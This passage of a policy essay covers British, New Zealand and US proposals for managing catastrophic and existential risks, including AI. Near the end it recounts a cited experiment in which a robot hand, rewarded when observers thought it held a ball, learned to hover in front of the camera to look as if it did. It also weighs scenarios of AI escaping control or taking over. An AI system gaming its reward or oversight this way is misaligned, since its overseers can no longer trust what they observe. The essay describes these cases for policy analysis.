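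The group also did less on technology than CSER had promised. None of the main projects that Hilton lists was specifically about AI. They include a report on risk management, an unpublished inquiry into long-term policy-making, and scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. The group worked on risk management and pandemics under Hilton, then turned towards defence and Ukraine after Baylon took over in 2022. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists large language models, the cybersecurity of AI systems and autonomous weapons as themes the group would have liked to explore.

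In early 2024 Baylon had to stop working for family reasons and there was no money to hire a replacement, so the group shut down. It registered again and resumed its events in November 2025, without Hilton. He now thinks he could have achieved more by working on particular risks than by trying to make government more far-sighted in general.

### Lord Bird's bill

John Bird founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell in the street, and sits in the House of Lords without a party. He came to the subject of future generations through poverty. He told the Lords that he was tired of watching governments respond to emergencies they could have prevented years earlier.

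He introduced a first version of his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in January 2020. The longer version of May 2021, in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, has 44 clauses. The main provisions are these:

- Ministers would consult the public for up to nine months, then set national wellbeing goals and review them every five years.
- Public bodies would have to set objectives that serve the goals, meet them and report on their progress every year.
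- Before changing a policy, a tax or public spending, a body would publish an assessment of the effect on its objectives, looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it did not need one.
- Within a year of each general election, ministers would publish a report on long-term trends and risks, with each department's plans for dealing with them.
- A Future Generations Commission would review public bodies and make recommendations, with advice from a panel of at least 50 citizens.
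- A joint committee of six MPs and six peers could examine bills and propose amendments.

A body could reject the Commission's recommendation if it had a good reason or chose an alternative, but it would have to publish its reasons. The Commission could investigate a body that it thought had broken its duties and ask the High Court for an order. Members of the public could also sue, and a court could impose a fine. In *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Explanatory Notes* (2021), Bird estimates that the Commission would cost about £2 million a year and the joint committee £486,000.

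Bird told the Lords that he had "nicked" the idea from Wales, whose 2015 Act also gives public bodies wellbeing duties and sets up oversight of them. Unlike the Welsh Act, which lists seven goals, Bird's bill would have left the goals to a consultation. The Welsh duties covered 44 named bodies when Jones and colleagues wrote, whereas Bird's would cover public bodies generally, apart from their devolved functions. He also proposed a group instead of a single commissioner like the one in Wales.

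Enforcement is the most important difference. In the second-reading debate (Parallel Parliament, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2021), the former judge Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd warned that the duties in the Welsh Act might be too vague to enforce and that the Act had no proper enforcement mechanism. He welcomed Bird's bill because it had a route to the High Court. He was probably a little optimistic, because the bill expressly lets a department choose another course, and one that published a respectable reason for ignoring the Commission would be hard to beat in court.

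Other peers doubted that anyone could plan for surprises. Lord Flight, a Conservative, said that the biggest events are usually outside our control and that nobody had forecast Covid. Lord Bourne, also a Conservative, countered that the government had rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and learned that the country had too few ventilators, but took no action. Because officials had already found the problem, better foresight would not have helped much there, but a duty to publish a plan and defend it to an outside body might have.

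The bill's passage through the Lords is weak evidence of how strong its support was. Several peers had looked forward to examining it clause by clause in committee, but the House skipped that stage in November 2021. The bill passed its third reading on 4 February 2022 and went to the Commons, where, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022), the MP Simon Fell was to co-sponsor it. The government never found time for it there, as Lord Brooke, a Labour supporter of the bill, had predicted, and it lapsed at the end of the session. Bird reintroduced it in July 2022, and that version also failed.

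### What the text requires on catastrophic risk and AI

The bill addresses catastrophic risk as well as wellbeing. The report after each election would have to assess "high-impact, low-probability risks", global risks and risks that may emerge or grow, for at least the next 25 years. Bird writes in his notes that the aim is to improve the country's preparedness for existential risk, and that the National Risk Register then covered only the next two years. Public bodies would also have to take account of the need to forecast and manage emerging risks to their objectives. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, would have to estimate the likelihood of total economic collapse.

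The bill does not mention AI or any other emerging technology. The phrase "existential risk" appears in the notes, which have no legal force, but not in the clauses. Jones and colleagues had asked for an explicit mandate on existential risks from technology, but the bill did not include one, even though their own parliamentary group supported it. A government could still have covered AI in its risk report, and by 2026 it would have looked foolish if it had not, but it could have met its duty with two paragraphs on the subject.

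The bill names three expert bodies whose advice ministers must consider when they write the report, all of which deal with climate or biodiversity. It does not require the Commission itself to have any technical expertise. The notes describe a commission with an expert from each country of the UK and some young people, but the clauses require neither.

The Commission's powers would also be limited to the public sector. It could demand information from public bodies, and according to Bird's notes, the duties would apply to private companies only when they carry out public functions. The bill would therefore cover a company's use of an AI system to run a benefits office, but not the training of a frontier model for sale. The first version of the bill, in January 2020, would have required companies to consider how their activities affect the country's wellbeing. That duty was vague, but it was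 the only provision in either bill aimed at the businesses that create the risk, and the 2021 bill left it out.

In the invented licensing case, with its 60-day deadline, the Commission could have advised the regulator, because it is a public body, and asked to see what the company had submitted, unless the law made that information confidential. The regulator would not have had to wait for the advice. If it ignored a formal recommendation, the Commission would normally have had to wait six months before investigating, and by then anyone could have been using the model. The bill works better for slower decisions, such as whether to have a licensing system at all. Even then, public bodies need not publish an impact assessment when they change a policy to safeguard national security, and ministers could classify much of AI policy as national security.

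### The charge of speaking for people who cannot answer

Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic". He objected particularly to Bird's explanatory notes, which cite academics who argue that democracy favours the living. He argued that the bill would stop people from voting for what they want because its supporters did not trust them. He added that earlier generations had built sewers and railways without a commission to tell them to think ahead.

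The sewers and railways are a weak comparison, since they also served the people who built them. A railway earns fares from the day it opens, but preventing a catastrophe brings in no such income. Moylan's point about democracy is harder to dismiss. Lord Thomas praised the bill because, with enforceable duties, politicians "could not give way to short-term or electoral interests". The two men expected much the same effect but disagreed about whether it was good. The Commission's members would serve for seven years, and voters could not remove them.

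Supporters can point to several safeguards. The public would help choose the goals, both Houses would have to approve the members, and a later Parliament could repeal the Act. Bird's notes also respond to the objection that nobody knows what future people will want by quoting the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who argues that we can safely assume they will not want to live with toxic chemicals and chronic disease. That is surely true, and it is even safer to assume they would not want humanity to go extinct. But these assumptions do little to settle the actual disagreement, which is over how much growth or medical progress to give up for a small reduction in risk.

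A second version of the objection concerns money and membership. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to studying existential risk. Both worked in the field, Kemp at CSER, the centre that had backed the parliamentary group. They argued that the approach unnecessarily ties the study of human extinction to longtermist ethics and relies on a moral outlook that most people do not share. A small group with unusual values could then recommend drastic measures on behalf of everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted research on extinction to continue, but in a more diverse field with more democratic ways of turning its findings into policy.

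Press reports later raised similar concerns about AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding an organisation that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies in Washington. Advisers in a legislator's office can affect the wording of a bill before the public hears of it, and critics worried that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harms AI was already causing.

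The British group fits part of this description. Longtermist donors funded it, one of them had helped to found the centre behind it, and its researchers proposed that institutes like their own should advise the government. Hilton's title, *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, describes more or less what the critics fear. But the donors do not seem to have steered the group closely. Hilton says its work followed the interests of its parliamentary members and also matched his own. He regrets not warning funders more clearly that the change of staff might leave them paying for work that did not match their aims. Any donors who hoped for a British AI policy instead funded scenarios for Ukraine and a bill that doesn't mention AI.

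Advocates can also reply that every cause in Parliament has backers, and that companies with present-day interests usually have far more money. This is a fair reply, but members of a trade association can leave it, while future people cannot sack a representative who gets their interests wrong. A mistake about what they need could therefore go uncorrected for a long time. Shulman and Thornley avoid much of this problem by asking governments to spend only what living citizens would support.

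Public funding would make a future-generations body less dependent on a few rich donors, and Bird's £2 million commission would have been a step towards that. Ministers could ignore the parliamentary group, but the commission could have taken them to court, which was the part of the proposal Moylan disliked most.

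## "Future Proof" and the UK's machinery for extreme risks

In June 2021, a month after Lord Bird introduced the longer version of his bill, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) proposed changing how ministers and civil servants themselves handle risk. The report, by eleven researchers, listed measures against extreme risks for the government to carry out within a year, and gave a price for many of them. Toby Ord is the philosopher whose estimates of danger Shulman and Thornley use. Sam Hilton, who then ran the parliamentary group, contributed the chapter on risk management.

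The leaders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published the report, knew the civil service well. Angus Mercer, the chief executive, had worked in the office of the international development secretary, and Sophie Dannreuther, the director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Most of the other authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or at CSER in Cambridge.

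### The case after Covid-19

Before Covid-19, Britain's pandemic plans assumed influenza and made no provision for a lockdown. The National Risk Register, the public list of dangers facing the country, estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100 people. Ord and colleagues feared that the government would now prepare for another coronavirus and repeat the mistake with the next disaster. They also thought time was short, because the public's new interest in prevention would fade like immunity after an infection.

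"Future Proof" bases its financial argument on the public deficit. Between March and November 2020, the official forecast for that year's deficit rose by £339 billion, from £55 billion to £394 billion. The recommendations with stated costs total about £53 million a year, plus £3 million for a one-off prize. The package would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another loss of this size by about 1 in 6,300. That is a good reason to try it, although the deficit is a crude measure of what the pandemic cost, several recommendations have no stated cost, and nobody can show that a few dozen extra officials would reduce the risk even that much.

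The report concentrates on biological threats and AI because the authors thought that climate change and nuclear weapons already received more attention from policymakers.

### What the researchers asked for

The AI chapter of "Future Proof" covers deliberate misuse, accidents, slower changes to society such as power concentrating in a few companies, and the possibility of a human-level AI whose aims conflict with ours. The funding requests are small by comparison. "Future Proof" asked for £600,000 a year to track AI progress, £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, and another £200,000 to test the security of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives.

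"Future Proof" also asked the government to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and the Ministry of Defence to rewrite its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The existing definition covered no system that anyone was building, because it required a machine to understand its commander's broader intentions.

The largest item was £35 million a year for computing power, free or at a discount, for researchers working on AI safety or on socially useful applications. Recent advances had needed budgets beyond the reach of universities, which left much of the field to companies with short-term commercial aims. Ord and colleagues also wanted more public money for safety research, without naming a sum, and listed four problems for it to work on:

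- alignment, or training a system to do what its makers intend;
- robustness, or making it behave well in situations it did not meet in training;
- interpretability, or understanding its internal workings;
- assurance, or gathering enough evidence to trust it when the stakes are high.

"Future Proof" recommended putting one body in charge of natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, at £1 million a year. A new Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer, for another £1 million, would bring biologists and security officials together. "Future Proof" also proposed a £3 million prize for clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample and comparing it with known pathogens. If this had been available at around £100 a sample, doctors could have seen early in 2020 that their patients had a new virus similar to SARS.

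The last biological recommendation was to require companies that make DNA to screen every order for dangerous pathogens. The AI chapter proposes nothing comparable, such as a licence for powerful models, a right to inspect them or a duty to report accidents. That was easier to defend in 2021, when models could do far less. But it meant that even the £35 million would have helped outsiders study AI without giving them access to the systems that mattered most. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did call for a national system for reporting AI incidents.

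### A discount rate instead of a guardian

In "Future Proof", Ord and colleagues do not propose a commissioner, ombudsman, citizens' assembly or committee to represent future people. Their closest proposal is a legal requirement for each new government to set out a long-term strategy, with a minister and a select committee to oversee its delivery.

"Future Proof" tries to protect future people mainly by changing how the Treasury discounts future costs and benefits. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging policies, tells officials to reduce them by 3.5% for each year of delay. At that rate, £1 billion of damage in 30 years counts as about £356 million today. At 2% it would count as £552 million, so a department could justify spending much more to prevent it. "Future Proof" recommends a lower rate that falls faster over time, with no reduction for impatience alone. It also recommends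 that the Green Book state that its formula fails for major disasters, since a disaster could shrink the economy.

A discount rate has some advantages over a guardian. It applies to every spending decision, and it doesn't require a salaried official who might claim a mandate from people who never elected them. But it works only when somebody has estimated the damage, and nobody may have tried to do that for a new technology.

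### The three lines of defence

The most expensive recommendation on risk management, at £8.3 million a year, is based on the "three lines of defence" structure common in business, especially in finance. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a central office oversees them, and independent auditors check the work. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, adapted this structure for the British government and estimated the cost of each post.

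| Line | Who would do the work | Staff | Yearly cost | Posts with AI in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight Risk Ownership Units in departments | 24 | £2.08 million | 3 |
| Second | A Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Risk Management | 11 | £999,000 | 1 |
| Third | An independent National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.02 million | 1 |

The departmental units would manage particular risks day to day, and their ministers would remain answerable for those risks. The Chief Risk Officer would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the plan to address it. The Institute would be outside government and would make its own assessments, test departments' plans and point out risks that no minister was responsible for. Its staff would need security clearance to read confidential papers, and an endowment would protect it from spending cuts.

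Some of the staffing is odd. By Ord's own estimates, AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, and a hundred times as likely as climate change. Yet the AI unit would have three people, as many as the climate unit and half as many as the biological one. He may have thought government could do less about AI, but he does not say so.

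The cost estimates are also rough. About half of the £8.26 million in his paper is a fund for carrying out the first changes, including the AI tracking and expert posts that *Future Proof* prices separately, so adding up the costs in *Future Proof* counts some items twice. A proposed safety authority for military software costs £538,000 a year in his paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*. These discrepancies are small compared with £339 billion, but a Treasury official would have noticed them.

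### An AI risk passes through the lines

The model in our invented licensing case can break into computer systems and might help a novice make a pathogen. Suppose the new structure has existed for two years when a company first applies to release the model.

The AI Risk Unit, in what was then the business department, would follow the research and warn its minister that such a model was coming. It would write a plan setting out whom a company should call, which minister can act and what the law allows. The health department's biological unit would prepare for the pathogen, and the Ministry of Defence's unit would prepare for the cyberattack.

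The official for AI at the Office for Risk Management would compare the three plans and might find that each department expected another to lead. The Chief Risk Officer could then put one minister in charge and ask for a better plan. The office would also carry out a vulnerability assessment, which considers the risk's likelihood and harm, the strength of existing safeguards, and how quickly the damage would spread.

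The Institute would then look for mistakes in the plan. Its AI expert might run an exercise in which thieves copy the model, and find that the plan relies on the company to report the theft, though no law requires it to. The Institute would send its findings to the Chief Risk Officer, whose duties include carrying out its recommendations.

When the company applied, officials would have a plan, a responsible minister and some practice, which is more than Bird's commission or a futures assembly could provide in 60 days. But this machinery only lets officials check other officials. It gives nobody the right to examine a company's model or delay its release, so the minister would need a separate law to do either.

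The Institute would also have trouble hiring experts. Its AI expert would earn £49,700, a small fraction of what a leading AI developer pays. In 2022 the government said that it struggled to recruit specialists in digital data because private employers pay more.

In 2013, after the banking crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk officers lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Ord seems aware of this danger, since he insists that the Chief Risk Officer be very senior and report to an independent chair as well as to the head of the civil service. He is less clear about where the office belongs. Ideally, he would build it out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, but also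 make it a public body outside any department.

Ord wants the Institute to be able to raise its own money, and one of its 13 staff would be a head of fundraising. This would make it harder for a minister to weaken the Institute by cutting its funding. However, Cremer and Kemp's worry about a small group with unusual values would apply strongly to a privately funded body that audits secret government plans.

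### The Lords inquiry

The strongest official support for a similar body came from Parliament. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning concluded that the pandemic had shown that the national system was deficient and inflexible. The committee heard 85 witnesses and used AI as one of its case studies. Its members also read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified analysis behind the public register. They found it biased against unlikely but severe risks and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret.

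Several witnesses said short terms of office lead ministers to neglect extreme risks. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, thought a minister for resilience would not help, because the Treasury would underfund that minister too. He wanted an independent body with statutory powers, which would publicise dangers and report every year on whether the government had acted.

The committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparations and publish its own analysis. Ord's Chief Risk Officer would manage the system and leave auditing to a separate institute, whereas the Lords' officer would also do much of the auditing. The Lords' version is simpler and further from ministers, but its head would have less authority to direct departments.

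A deeper disagreement concerns what to prepare for. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning wanted to move away from forecasting separate dangers and towards general resilience, with stronger local services, better-informed citizens and more use of volunteers. This makes sense for power cuts, floods or an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but it does little against a danger that would kill everyone or permanently remove people's control over AI. Somebody has to study the particular technology and prevent those disasters, which is why Ord proposed a separate unit for AI.

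In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office agreed with the principle of the new office but put off a decision until after a review of crisis management and the public inquiry into Covid-19. It also warned that a new structure could weaken the accountability of the people who manage the risks. This objection is serious, because a minister can share the blame for a bad plan if a Chief Risk Officer approved it. But without an outside check, ministers judge their own plans, and voters find out how good those plans were only after a disaster.

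The government accepted some of the Lords committee's other requests. It had already set up a new ministerial committee to replace one that stopped work in 2019, and it promised more training in risk and in thinking about the future. Martin Rees, who had sat on the Lords committee, was not satisfied and told the House in January 2023 that "we are still in denial" about new mega-threats, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records.

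### Resilience policy since 2022

The government had already published its Resilience Framework in December 2022. The framework created a Head of Resilience, who encourages good practice and sets guidance from inside the Cabinet Office. The role resembles the Chief Risk Officer but lacks Ord's proposed power to hold ministers to account.

The idea of an independent body came up again in July 2024, when Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, presented its first findings. Her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* described a single independent statutory body for preparedness as the last and most important of her proposals. It would give strategic advice to the governments of all four nations, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response. She also asked for outside experts to challenge official orthodoxy. Ord and colleagues had similarly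 proposed a permanent "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker or critic, at a cost of £800,000 a year.

Ministers replied in January 2025. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that they broadly agreed with the Inquiry but avoided several of its proposals, including the new body. In 2022 the Cabinet Office had postponed its decision on such a body until the Inquiry reported.

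They were more willing to improve what government already did. The UK Government planned to hold a large national exercise every year from 2024 to 2028, including one on a pandemic in 2025, and to open a UK Resilience Academy in April 2025. The Inquiry had asked for a public report within three months of each exercise, but the government said reports on the largest exercises might take up to a year. In July 2025 it published a Resilience Action Plan, which it cites, along with changes to its crisis structures, in its response to the Inquiry's second report.

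AI now has a place in this system, though not a prominent one. The 2023 National Risk Register plotted acute risks, such as floods and cyberattacks, by likelihood and impact. It mentioned AI separately, among the chronic risks, which build up over years. The government's Chronic Risks Analysis, published with the action plan in 2025, also treats AI as a long-term pressure that can make other dangers worse.

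Treating AI as a chronic risk suits disinformation or the gradual loss of jobs. It suits sudden harms less well, because officials can rehearse a risk classed as acute as a single event with a worst case and a response. Some existing plans would carry over to an AI-assisted cyberattack, since it would still be a cyberattack. A model that escaped its developer's control could do its damage in a day, and it would not fit any of the usual types of emergency.

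### What followed and what the report caused

The government has done a good deal of what *Future Proof* asked. The table gives the main recommendations, with prices from the report.

| Recommendation | Yearly price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI safety and public-interest research | £35 million | Adopted on a larger scale, through the national AI Research Resource |
| Tracking AI progress | £600,000 | Adopted in another form, mainly at the AI Security Institute |
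| More technical AI experts in government | £1.5 million | Adopted in part, mainly at the same institute |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | None given | Adopted in part: a 2022 pledge of human control over decisions to use the weapons |
| A usable definition of autonomous weapons | None given | Dropped: ministers declined in 2024 to adopt an official definition |
| One body for all biological threats | £1 million | Adopted in part: one strategy in 2023, but several bodies |
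| Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer | £1 million | Council adopted in the 2023 strategy |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | None given | Adopted in part: voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Lower discount rate | None given | Not adopted in the Green Book's 2022 edition |
| Chief Risk Officer | Part of £8.3 million | Adopted in part, as a Head of Resilience |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | Part of £8.3 million | Not adopted; ministers also passed over the Inquiry's similar body |

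Some of this was already under way before the report was published. Three months earlier, in March 2021, the government's review of security and foreign policy had promised a resilience strategy and more attention to unlikely catastrophes. It had also announced an outside review of how officials assess risk. Ord and colleagues welcomed these promises and tried to influence how the government kept them.

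It is also unclear whether *Future Proof* influenced the Lords committee or whether both drew on the same conversations. The House appointed the committee in October 2020, eight months before the report appeared, but the two projects shared many people. Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who contributed to the biosecurity chapter, gave evidence to the committee, as did Letwin, who had endorsed the report. Rees and Des Browne endorsed the report and sat on the committee. Witnesses from the nuclear industry and from statistics also asked for independent scrutiny, so the idea did not depend on this group.

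The AI measures have an even stronger alternative explanation. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to prime ministers' attention, and the government would probably have bought powerful computers anyway, because it wanted them for economic growth as well as safety. The Biosecurity Leadership Council is better evidence of influence, because the government adopted the proposal and kept its name. However, Britain already had a leadership council for synthetic biology, which the researchers had cited as a model.

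The government was willing to pay for computers, experts, exercises and advice, but much less willing to let an outsider audit its plans, although Ord, the Lords committee and the Covid-19 Inquiry had each proposed it. It is harder to win support for a body that can embarrass ministers than for one that helps them, even when it costs about £1 million a year.

The report's greatest influence may have come through the people who worked on it. Jade Leung, one of three contributors to the AI chapter, was working at OpenAI in 2021 and later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, where she could help build the technical capacity that, according to the chapter, government lacked.

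## Offices designed for extreme risks in New Zealand and the United States

British ministers have resisted letting an outside body audit their plans for disasters. In November 2021, five months after *Future Proof*, two researchers proposed such a body for New Zealand, one that would answer to Parliament instead of ministers. A year later the US Congress ordered existing officials to assess global catastrophes and plan for them, without creating a new office. Both designs start from a list of catastrophes rather than from sustainable development, and both cover AI.

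### The gaps in New Zealand's planning

Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, wrote *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021) and paid for the work themselves. They call Covid-19 a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predict and governments ignore. New Zealand, like Britain, had planned for flu. Its decision makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be the most effective measures.

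New Zealand's 2019 disaster resilience strategy focused on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, and did not mention global catastrophic or existential risks. Boyd and Wilson think most of the danger probably comes from human activity, including biological threats, nuclear winter and AI whose aims conflict with ours.

The government also had a national risk register, reportedly covering 42 risks, but kept it secret. After the Christchurch mosque attacks, officials released a partial summary of the terrorism entry, which listed the threat as "very high", at a media organisation's request. The public still could not tell how officials had rated the threat before the attacks, and so could not judge whether the register worked.

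Publishing the register would solve only part of the problem. Boyd and Wilson point out that Britain's public register included a nuclear attack but not the nuclear winter that might follow, and contained one passing mention of AI. A register that omits very rare events can omit most of the expected harm. A disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all five million New Zealanders accounts for 500 deaths a year on average, even though it will almost certainly not happen this year.

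A new law offered a partial remedy by requiring the head of every government department, since 2020, to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years, independently of ministers. Each briefing must look at least ten years ahead. In *Current and future generations must flourish* (2021), a blog post about their proposal, Boyd and Wilson welcome the briefings but note that a department need not cover all its responsibilities, or any issue it is already working on. Every department could therefore publish a good briefing without any discussing an AI catastrophe. Nobody had the job of comparing the briefings and deciding which danger mattered most.

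### Why they chose an officer of Parliament

Boyd and Wilson wanted a body that would look ahead, consider all the risks together, coordinate the response, stay out of party politics, work in the open, adapt, and be accountable for the result. They compared eight possible structures.

| Structure | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to decision makers | Secretive, and open to political use |
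| Parliamentary commissioner | Independent, with a clear duty to advise | Government can ignore the advice |
| Select committee | Can run inquiries and may last | Political, and makes too little use of experts |
| Commission, like the one on climate change | Independent advice | Too far from the centre to set priorities |
| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialists in decisions under uncertainty | Work can change with the adviser |
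| Ministry for the Future | Could bring many experts together | Its minister could constrain it |
| Auditor-General | Already exists, reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
| Advisers in every agency | Know each agency's subject | Familiar issues may crowd out new ones |

One proposal for New Zealand is a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks, modelled on the country's existing commissioner for the environment and working with a select committee. The commissioner would report to Parliament, so no minister could soften the advice before publication. A science adviser has less protection. Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser, started a series of reports on risk, but it stopped when his term ended and the government changed.

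Boyd and Wilson admit that governments sometimes ignore the environment commissioner, and that a new government can abolish an independent agency. They want the law to guarantee the commissioner's funding and require regular reports. This would help protect the commissioner from neglect, but not from a hostile majority in Parliament.

The proposed job is large. The commissioner would:

- review existing policies, and test plans by having independent experts look for ways they could fail;
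- improve the risk register and publish reports on catastrophic risks that look 50 years or more ahead;
- examine any major government decision that nobody could reverse;
- help department heads with the risk sections of their briefings;
- press for international cooperation, especially with Australia.

Boyd and Wilson also suggest an online tool that would let people change the assumptions behind a risk ranking and see how the order shifts. This is one of their better ideas, because a ranking of catastrophes depends heavily on how much one values future people, and official lists usually leave that choice unstated.

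Boyd and Wilson describe the new body's functions much more clearly than its powers. They write that an office of Parliament could have "wide powers" but do not list them or give a budget or number of staff. They also want the body to be accountable for overseeing the measures that reduce risk, but it would be unfair to hold a commissioner accountable for measures that ministers were free to reject. Ord's three lines of defence avoid this problem because the minister stays responsible and the outside institute only checks.

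### AI on a New Zealand list

AI would fall within the commissioner's remit. Boyd and Wilson list it among the global catastrophic risks and criticise *Uncertain but Inevitable*, a 2021 report by Gluckman and his colleague Anne Bardsley, for leaving out unaligned AI.

AI might still get little attention under the proposal to rank risks by the average yearly harm that action could avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes an expected 50 deaths a year in New Zealand and nuclear winter causes five. If the country could remove a thousandth of the AI risk but a tenth of the nuclear winter risk, working on AI would save 0.05 lives a year and storing food would save 0.5. Nuclear winter would therefore rank first, even though the expected death toll from AI is ten times as high.

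That would probably be a sensible result for a small country that builds no frontier models. Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand to concentrate on threats that could start there and on those it is unusually well placed to survive. The country's remoteness, temperate climate and plentiful farmland could help humanity outlast a pandemic or a volcanic winter, but distance offers little protection from AI.

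On AI, the commissioner would therefore mostly speak in international talks and criticise the government's own decisions. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General had suggested that more countries appoint commissioners for future generations. Boyd and Wilson hoped the commissioner they proposed would organise joint work with Australia and the Pacific islands.

Other New Zealand proposals have followed natural disasters. After the destructive weather of early 2023, Gluckman and Bardsley's *Risk listening* called for a national risk assessment authority, citing a deep disconnect between risk science and decisions. Like the commissioner, the authority would have a central view of risk, though the argument for it starts from storms. The government's new emergency management bill had its first reading in December 2025. According to Scoop's *Emergency Management Bill (No 2)*, a government speaker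 said in the debate that the country must pay attention to all hazards, natural and man-made, but justified the changes by pointing to a recent cyclone and floods in Auckland. A better emergency service would help after any catastrophe, but it would not identify risks that ministers had overlooked.

### What Congress ordered

The American law began as a bill to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in June 2022, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). That bill did not pass, but Congress passed a revised version in December as part of the annual defence act. The final text assigns the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters.

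Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the risk of human extinction. Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". The last category plainly covers AI, though the law does not name it.

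The Secretary had to report to four congressional committees within a year and must report again every ten years. The report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, analyse the most worrying threats, forecast whether the risk will rise or fall in the next decade, and explain what limits the government's ability to assess it. Officials from 16 parts of government must contribute, including those responsible for nuclear security, public health and technical standards.

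To help keep people alive after a disaster, the Act requires a new annex on catastrophes in each of the standing plans that federal agencies have for working together in emergencies. The annex must explain how the government would meet civilians' basic needs, warn the public when danger rises, and cope if several kinds of critical infrastructure failed for a long time. The Act also requires a national exercise to test the strategy. These duties would be valuable after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but they bind only federal officials, not AI developers.

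### How RAND assessed AI

Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND, a large American policy institute, for the assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed published, unclassified research on six hazards, choosing AI and synthetic biology to represent emerging technologies. They asked how each hazard could cause a catastrophe and how good the evidence was. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes people's control over their surroundings. A future in which AI left everyone alive but powerless would therefore count in this assessment, but not in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

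They could give numbers for some hazards. An asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once every 10 million years, and a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years. They gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe and called its likelihood "deeply uncertain", a term analysts use when they cannot agree on how the causes interact or how likely the outcomes are.

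Willis and colleagues argue that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical force and mainly makes existing dangers worse. A hostile group could use it to plan an attack, or a badly designed system could do harm while pursuing the goal it was given. In one experiment they describe, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. A similar failure in a military warning system might convince a leader that enemy missiles were coming. They are more cautious about how much AI adds to the risk of pandemics, because someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs a laboratory and the skill to make it.

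They were sceptical that AI would take control from humans, finding "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and saying nobody could know the odds over a century. This is the weakest part of the assessment. They also report little evidence of any kind about the likelihood of AI catastrophe, so the lack of evidence for a takeover is little help in judging whether one will happen. The two works they cite here concern AI consciousness and whether language models' abilities really appear suddenly. Answering either question would not settle whether people could lose control of a capable system. Elsewhere they warn against treating low confidence as low probability.

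The chapter is also out of date. It describes existing AI systems as "narrow", meaning each works in a single domain. That was already doubtful for the chatbots of 2024, and it does not fit the coding agents that OpenAI now tests on research tasks lasting several hours. The chapter also counts as progress a 2023 presidential order that required developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

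The law had asked for expert estimates of the total risk. It allowed an exception where estimates were not "feasible and credible", but only for particular threats. Willis and colleagues did not include estimating the total among their tasks. They thought asking experts for probabilities would probably not work for hazards so new or poorly understood. They cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%, but they treat such figures as a record of opinion.

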